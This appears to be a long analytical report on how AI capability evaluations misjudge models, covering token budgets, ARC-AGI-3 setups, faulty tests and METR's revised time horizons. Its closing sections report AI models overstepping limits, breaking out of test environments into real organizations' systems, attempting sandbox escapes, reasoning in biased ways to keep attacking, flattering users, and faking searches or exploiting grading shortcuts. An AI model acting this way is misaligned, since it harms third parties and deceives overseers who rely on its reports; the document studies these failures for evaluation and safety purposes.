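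The error is systematic because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI finds that the tokens *N* a model needs for a task grow roughly as *N* = *a* · *t*ᵇ, where *t* is the time a skilled person would take, *a* is a constant and *b* is between about 0.7 and 1. A fixed budget *B* therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks, those that would take a skilled person more than (*B*/*a*)^(1/*b*). By this formula, a budget 20 times as large should allow tasks at least 20 times as long. The measured horizons rose only six- or sevenfold, which suggests that the budget was one of several limits on the models' performance.

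Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones, so the same method can underestimate capability by more with each generation. An elicitation gap measured on older models may therefore be too small for current ones. Among models released over the past year, AISI's estimated rate of progress was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

The effect varies a great deal by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. Scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on the mathematics test FrontierMath and by 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. They rose by about one point on TerminalBench and by 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, both software tests, and hardly at all on the medical test HealthBench. The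 FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

The small software gains need careful interpretation because McFadyen and colleagues started from a high token budget. Published evaluations of these two tests already allow as many as 7 million and 16 million tokens. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both results can be correct, and an evaluator with a small budget would still miss a good deal of a model's capability.

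AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest budget at which a result is informative. In another of its cybersecurity series, however, AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple agent, though it said both understate what models can do. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI knowingly accepted this underestimate in order to compare models, and it misleads only readers who treat the time horizon as the limit of what the models can do.

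### What a model carries from one step to the next

The games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI then ran the model with two of its own settings, which kept the reasoning between steps and summarized older material instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, above the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

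The gap persisted in later models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% in a setup that preserves its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The three gaps are about 30, 37 and 30 points. The last is the largest possible gap for a model that scores 70.3% in the standard setup.

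A larger budget does not explain the difference, since Astra's best run cost about $19,000 in the adapted setup and $26,000 in the standard one. On games that it solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one. At the "low" reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one. When the model lost its earlier reasoning, it evidently had to spend effort recovering what it had already worked out.

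ARC Prize responded by publishing both results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels the two setups. The gap remains, but it is now much harder to mistake the lower score for the most the model can do. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9%.

### When the setup adds the capability

Some of these higher scores may not mean the earlier scores were wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes Astra's result to the harness, the software around the model. On that reading, 62.7% was an accurate score for the model, and 99.9% is the score of a different system.

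The objection is weak here because the adapted setup let the model keep its own earlier reasoning but supplied no outside knowledge and no tool for solving the games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts such settings if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test, but he rejects software that contains knowledge of the test's format.

The objection is stronger when the model gets tools. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and Astra wrote maze solvers, search programs and models of particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter. Anthropic made a similar distinction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With software handling the low-level steps, the model extracted all the target data in two of three simulated network attacks.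 Anthropic did not regard the result as a sign of immediate harm because the software did not yet work outside those scenarios.

A re-test's relevance to safety depends on whether people who might cause harm could get the tools the model used. Debuggers and Python are freely available, so Naptime exposed an error in Meta's reasoning. Results obtained with software that works only on one simulated network are much weaker evidence about real attacks.

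Feedback raises the same issue. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. Humanity's Last Exam scores rose by 15.5 points with this feedback and by 8.3 points without it. Someone who asks a model a question because they don't know the answer can't provide such feedback, so 8.3 points is the better estimate of the gain they would see. Even that figure is too high, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. But a hacker usually finds out whether a break-in has worked, so the objection applies to part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam but not to most of the cybersecurity gain.

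### Faults in the test itself

A faulty test can hide a capability even when the evaluator prompts and equips the model well. Glazunov and Brand found two such faults in CyberSecEval 2. Its memory-corruption tests did not detect crashes consistently. When the tests used a standard tool for catching memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt rose from 0.16 to 0.32 with the same prompt. The buffer-overflow prompt also did not state that the model had to exploit a memory error. Adding one sentence with this instruction raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score with Naptime from 0.26 to 0.72.

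A third fault had the opposite effect. Many of the memory-corruption programs crashed on any character that was not a letter or digit, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw. After Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The first version of their re-test had therefore exaggerated the benefit of better elicitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also found a shortcut in one of Anthropic's hacking challenges, by searching the computer's files for the secret text instead of breaking in.

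Wrong answer keys and unfair grading programs limit how high a model can score. If 10% of the tasks reject correct solutions, a perfect model will score only 90%. A model that scores 88% is then much closer to perfect than it looks, and no model can reach a danger threshold of 95%. Question sets such as Humanity's Last Exam depend on their answer keys, and software tests such as SWE-bench Verified depend on the programs that check each repair. People had reviewed the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but Anthropic still restricted its hard subset to 42 tasks that it considered valid.

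### Outdated models in academic papers

Academic research can understate what AI can do, even when the testing is sound, if better models were available than the one tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models, and could place the models from 12,668 of them on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing, and this gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

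The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers don't say when testing took place. Among 746 papers that do, the median lag is 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Estimated dates may have inflated the headline figure, but researchers who report their dates may also choose their models more carefully.

Weak elicitation is harder to detect from a published paper. Only about 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclose whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on. Small shortfalls can also accumulate. In Gringras and Salahshoor's illustration, nine independent factors that each preserve 95% of a model's performance together leave 63% of it. Naptime's results suggest that such factors interact, so the real loss could be larger or smaller.

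An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A newer model's success would refute such a claim but not the paper's finding about the older model. Gringras and Salahshoor did not re-run any of the evaluations, so they cannot determine how many conclusions are wrong. Their audit does show that many papers omit the information readers need to judge how far the results understate what current models can do.

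### Which causes came back

The table sorts the underestimates by cause. "Same study" means the researchers measured both figures themselves, so nobody had relied on the lower one in the meantime.

| Cause | Model and test | Lower figure | Higher figure | Delay | Change of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools or written reasoning | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.05 | 0.71 | Under 6 months | None in the next version of the tests |
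| Too few attempts | GPT-4 Turbo with tools, buffer overflow | 0.71 | 1.00 | Same study | None in the next version of the tests |
| Too few attempts | Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | Not stated | New score allows several attempts |
| Too few tokens | Recent model, cybersecurity time horizon | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | Same study | Tests at several budgets |
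| Too few tokens | Six models, Humanity's Last Exam | Score at usual budget | 11.9 points more | Same study | Tests at several budgets |
| Lost reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 38.3% | Under 6 months | General-purpose settings allowed |
| Lost reasoning | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | Same day | Both scores published |
| Lost reasoning | GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% | Not stated | Both scores published |
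| No post-training | GPT-4, 195 mixed tasks | 5% | 30% | Same study | Advice to train models before testing |
| Simple prompts and tools | GPT-4, 195 mixed tasks | 30% | 38% (not significant) | Same study | Advice to add a safety margin |
| Unreliable crash detection | GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption | 0.16 | 0.32 | Under 6 months | Better detector in the re-test |
| Unclear instructions | Gemini 1.5 Flash, buffer overflow | 0.26 | 0.72 | Same study | Clearer prompt in the re-test |
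| Unresolved | Sonnet 3.6, four RE-Bench tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 | Higher figure came first | Plan to reduce differences in setup |

Allowing too few attempts is the clearest recurring cause of underestimated capability. Naptime measured its effect in 2024, and it later distorted Google DeepMind's score in a different field. Allowing several attempts would have prevented both errors. Missing tools were also a recurring problem, in CyberSecEval 3 and in some of Anthropic's biology tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave the model no search or bioinformatics tools. Anthropic no longer relied on those biology tests to rule out danger, and without a re-test nobody knows how much the missing tools mattered.

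Token limits and lost reasoning continued to lower scores after evaluators had identified them, but by then evaluators were disclosing the problem or publishing a second score, which reduced the risk of a false conclusion. Grading faults also recurred, but they were only loosely similar. In 2026, a grading program capped GPT-6 Astra's scores on browser flaws, and the crash detector that repaired CyberSecEval 2 would not have fixed that fault.

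Future evaluations are more likely to repeat errors caused by limited budgets and standard setups than errors that are easy to correct. Evaluators often have a reason to keep those limits and setups, since extra attempts and tokens cost money and a standard setup makes models easier to compare. They have no such reason to keep an unclear prompt, which one sentence can fix.

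## A measurement series that was repeatedly revised: METR's time horizons

Most re-tests compare two scores for one model, and the original evaluators seldom said how far off their score might be. METR has published time horizons since March 2025, each with a 95% interval, and it revised its method three times in 2026. This makes it possible to compare how much the values changed with the error METR had allowed for.

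### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The AI Security Institute's cybersecurity figures use an 80% chance instead. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

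METR first times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable times, it uses an expert's estimate. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

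Each model then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also check the runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half) and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* · (1/4)^(1/*β*). For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes if *β* = 1 and less than four minutes if *β* = 0.5. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates the fit.

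METR computes the interval by resampling. It draws families of tasks at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval shows how much the estimated horizon depends on which tasks METR used. Every repetition uses the same human completion times and the same kind of curve, so mistakes in either do not widen the interval.

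Extra attempts at the same task add limited information because their results tend to match. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of different tasks, and METR has never had many long tasks.

METR's 2025 paper estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024.

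### January 2026: more tasks

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others, which took the set from 170 tasks to 228. It also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, a program from the AI Security Institute. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and these are the figures for seven of them, in minutes:

| Model | Old estimate | Old 95% interval | New estimate | Change | Inside old interval |
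|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110–1,268 | 320 | +11% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68–281 | 214 | +55% | Yes |
| o3 | 94 | 48–165 | 121 | +29% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 44–144 | 101 | +18% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 28–94 | 60 | +7% | Yes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 4.0–16.1 | 3.6 | −57% | No |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 2.5–10.3 | 3.5 | −35% | Yes |

Six of the seven new estimates fell inside the old interval, but this is less reassuring than it seems because 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old set. If all the tasks had been new and both estimates equally precise, about five in six would have landed inside by chance. The shared tasks should have made the estimates move less than that, so nearly all of them should have stayed inside. Seven models are also too few to show whether the old intervals were reliable, especially since they all attempted the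 same tasks.

The revision lowered the estimated time horizons of both versions of GPT-4 and raised those of all five newer models, so the estimated trend became steeper. The doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, which means time horizons grew 6.9 times a year instead of 4.6. The new doubling time was barely inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days.

Some readers thought the change was larger. *METR Time Horizons* reported growth of ten times a year and contrasted it with an old figure of 3.3 times. But the old figure comes from the trend since 2019, and METR's estimate of the doubling time for that trend stayed at 196 days. That estimate could hardly have changed much, because METR reused the old time horizon estimates for the earliest models.

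METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and a smaller part to the new software. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software than with the new, which is a small elicitation gap in METR's own work. METR also thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The old and new figures therefore measure slightly different things, so a difference between them does not prove that the old figure was wrong.

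Most of the causes were already known from earlier evaluations. METR removed or rewrote tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty, or models could easily cheat on them. Glazunov and Brand had found all three problems in Meta's tests in 2024.

The revision narrowed the intervals. For Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, mainly because METR now had 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 (16%), compared with six of the 14 (43%) before. The intervals still narrowed because resampling treats an expert's guess as if it were a measured time.

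### March 2026: a mistake in the fitting

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. METR first estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval that reached 98 hours, according to Natural20's *The scariest chart in AI*. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, and the estimate fell to just under 12 hours.

Alexander Barry explains the mistake in a research note for METR. The fitting program was supposed to find the values of *h* and *β* that best matched the results, but it also applied a penalty proportional to *β*², which made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% near the right-hand end of the data, and a shallower curve reaches 50% further right. The penalty therefore exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent estimates by up to 20% and changed older ones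 less.

The correction was small compared with the intervals, but it went in the opposite direction from most of the January changes. It also had a new kind of cause, an error in the analysis rather than in the tasks or the way METR ran the models. The January revision had not fixed this error, and resampling could not reveal it because METR applied the penalty in every repetition.

### How saturation widened the intervals again

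A test is saturated when models solve nearly all its tasks, so it can no longer distinguish between strong models. Scores on an ordinary test then cluster just below 100%. A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation makes the estimate unstable instead.

Rearranging the formula gives *h* = *t* · (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*β*). METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that *β* is about 0.6. With that slope, a model that succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours, and one that succeeds on 70% has a horizon of 33 hours. Among 31 long tasks, that ten-point difference is about three tasks. The real fit also uses shorter tasks, which reduces the effect, but those tasks provide little information about where a strong model starts to fail.

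METR's corrected interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was 5.5 times the estimate, a wider margin than Opus 4.5 had before the January revision, even though METR had more than doubled its supply of long tasks only weeks earlier. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

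Barry's note gives an example of how unstable the estimates had become. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's results.

A few tasks could change a horizon just as much. Without the tasks METR had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons moved by only 5–10%. Nearly all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores were genuine. *How to game the METR plot* had already pointed out that only 14 tasks lay in the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025, so one or two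 extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. Developers were also training models on similar cybersecurity and machine-learning work for commercial reasons.

### Errors the intervals leave out

Finding one mistake led Barry to look for others. The note estimates how much each source of uncertainty could change the 50% horizons:

| Source of uncertainty | Estimated effect on 50% horizons |
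|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction (already in the intervals) |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them, little change for most models |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| More complex statistical models | Unclear, but probably not enough to leave the intervals |

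The errors in the human times are large. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because a five-hour task that an expert overestimates at 15 hours is counted among the longest. Limiting every task to eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

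Most of these corrections would lower the leading models' 50% horizons, whereas errors in capability tests usually understate what a model can do. METR's method also converts passes and failures into human time, and that conversion can err in either direction. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest uncertainty and finds that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the intervals. By that assessment, the intervals were wide enough to cover errors they weren't designed for. If METR had used 1,000 tasks with the same faulty times, the intervals would have been too narrow to cover those errors.

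Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, is similarly cautious. In a METR note on the method's limits, Kwa admits to having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kwa trusts the long-run growth rate more, which is what the paper set out to measure.

### Two outside reanalyses

METR publishes its results and code, so outsiders have been able to check that view. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 26 models on the 228 tasks in October 2026. METR fits its curve by assuming that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation from the data, and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,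 though both are tenfold increases.

Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The improvement was greatest for models with horizons of 2–15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. This may help explain why the GPT-4 estimates changed so much in January. Where task difficulty barely changes with task length, a small change in a model's success rate greatly changes its estimated horizon. The methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

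*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. METR averages only the successful attempts, and including the failed ones raised horizons by 28–47%. METR had left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, so the right correction is probably smaller. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

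The trend holds up better than the levels because if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time is unaffected. The trend changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. For example, if METR recorded one-hour tasks correctly but recorded ten-hour tasks as 12.6 hours, with the error growing steadily as tasks get longer, a true doubling time of 144 days would appear as 131 days. METR has few measured times for long tasks, so it cannot rule out an error of this kind. ErnestScribbler raises the opposite possibility, that METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make hard tasks look too short and progress too slow.

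### November 2026: longer tasks

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's series on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

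That is about 110 days, which is within the January interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023, near the fast end. The comparison is approximate because the two figures may cover different periods. Compared with METR's January estimate of 89 days for models since 2024, 110 days would be a slowdown.

METR had added long tasks in January partly to avoid saturation, but it had to add longer ones ten months later because models had caught up. Saturation is the clearest case in the series of a known cause of error returning after a fix. The January fix worked for the models of the time, but it could not last while horizons were doubling every few months.

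Longer tasks may also bring a new error. Nguyen and Fithian had warned in October that there is no reason to expect the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is to stay the same beyond the range METR had tested. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above a day, as it does between two and 30 minutes, horizons could jump with little real progress. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

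METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Timing software tasks more accurately would not have revealed either weakness.

### Measuring a model and forecasting the next one

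On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, used the series to forecast the time horizon at the end of the year. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year-end. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a higher median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

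By March 5, Cotra considered the forecast much too low. Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours with ten months of the year left. Cotra did not take that figure literally, because its confidence interval was very wide, but no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours, though Cotra cautioned that METR might not be able to build tasks long enough to check it.

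The November results support the first part of that reassessment, because a working week is about 40 hours, well above the January median and about equal to the 80th percentile. The results do not yet settle the second part. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September and horizons double every 3.6 months, the leading models would reach roughly 80 hours by the end of the year.

Most of the forecast's error came from the growth rate, and very little came from the starting measurement. Starting from Opus 4.5's original 4 hours 49 minutes, the trend since 2019 gives about 17 hours at the end of 2026. The 131-day doubling time that METR published later in January gives 31 hours, and a doubling time of 110 days gives 44. METR's revision of Opus 4.5's horizon changed the starting point by only 11%. Cotra saw which way the trend was likely to be wrong and adjusted for it, but not by enough.

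METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 held up, even though the best measured horizon more than doubled within three months of the model's release. No interval around Opus 4.5's score could have allowed for that increase, however well METR had calculated it. A poor forecast is therefore not an evaluation failure, though the two are easy to confuse because results go out of date so quickly.

Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for much longer tasks, because a team can split a month-long project into parts, whereas a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide. A model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any length. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed instead measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it.

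### What one evaluator's series can establish

METR's revisions are better evidence that its estimates are consistent than that they are accurate. Nobody knows a model's true time horizon, so a new estimate that falls inside an old interval shows only that two versions of the method agree. Both versions can be wrong in the same way if they rely on the same inaccurate measurements of how long tasks take humans. To learn how often the intervals contain the true horizon, evaluators would need to test the method on models whose abilities they already knew.

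Three revisions by one organization are also not enough to estimate how often other evaluators fail. The revisions shared tasks, models and human completion times, so they are not independent trials. METR's openness makes its errors easier to find than a more secretive evaluator's.

METR's time horizons also cover a narrow range of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on which tasks and people are chosen. Kwa reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use models. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons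 were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam converted scores from a different index into METR's units. The rest is a reason not to apply METR's figures to ordinary office work, but not evidence that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

The revisions also don't show whether an error in a time horizon would change a safety decision. Suppose a developer had promised stricter safeguards for any model with a horizon above 16 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate was below that limit both before and after the March correction, so the mistake would not have changed the developer's decision. But the interval extended to 66 hours, and a developer who looked only at the estimate would have missed that the horizon could have been above the limit.

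## Safety judgments that later evidence overturned

METR publishes its time horizons as numbers with confidence intervals. Most release decisions rest on less precise judgments, such as that a model behaves well or that its risk is "very low", which are harder to check. Since 2025, however, clear evidence from users, outside testers and developers' own records has contradicted several of these judgments.

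### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the older version on April 28. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

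OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. The update's results on standard test sets, including tests of behavior, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

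The A/B test was an especially poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and its A/B tests rely partly on the same ratings. A sycophantic model would do well in such a test because it pleases users. Recruiting more users would have made the result more precise without making it a better guide to safety.

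OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which some users would try a model before its release.

### An untested behavior in GPT-5.1

After these changes, another untested behavior still reached users. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it as the only significant new misbehavior they know of in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 releases they studied.

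Calculator hacking is far less serious than encouraging people to act on impulse. A sycophancy test would not have caught calculator hacking, so the two failures have different causes, and OpenAI's fix may have worked for sycophancy. But launch tests still had the broader weakness of finding only what someone had thought to measure.

Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 continue real conversations between users and its predecessor, then searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. The search would have found calculator hacking before release, but that is a single, fairly common behavior, so the result is only limited evidence that the method would find others.

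### The testing incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, three organizations disclosed that AI models had acted against real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts the first disclosure, which OpenAI made on July 21. Several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

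Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. On August 4 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had exceeded the scope of a test in ways that affected real people. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs, or 21%.

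Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left a connection open. AISI, by contrast, had allowed access deliberately, which was its standard practice at the time. In both cases the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same conduct. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehavior this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no permitted solution.

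Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, also revised some of what Anthropic had concluded in July:

| Question | Answer on July 30 | Answer on September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents were there? | Three | Four |
| What went wrong? | Mainly the test setup | The setup and the models' conduct |
| Did the newest model stop because it behaves better? | Possibly | It may have been luck |

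The first account relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. For the later study, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. With clearer signs that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the conduct to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

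The newest of the three models had stopped its attack after realizing that its target was real, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers reran that model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The original incident was therefore weak evidence that the model tended to stop, as Anthropic had partly acknowledged at the time by warning against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

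The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed the relevant transcripts, so its first count was wrong. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material requested by METR, an outside evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity.

### How newer models behaved in a replication

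Anthropic next built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and ran each of eight models through it. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
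| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

The ranking is more informative than the percentages, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, which pushes the rates up. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Even the ranking depends on the scenario. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape a restricted environment in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%.

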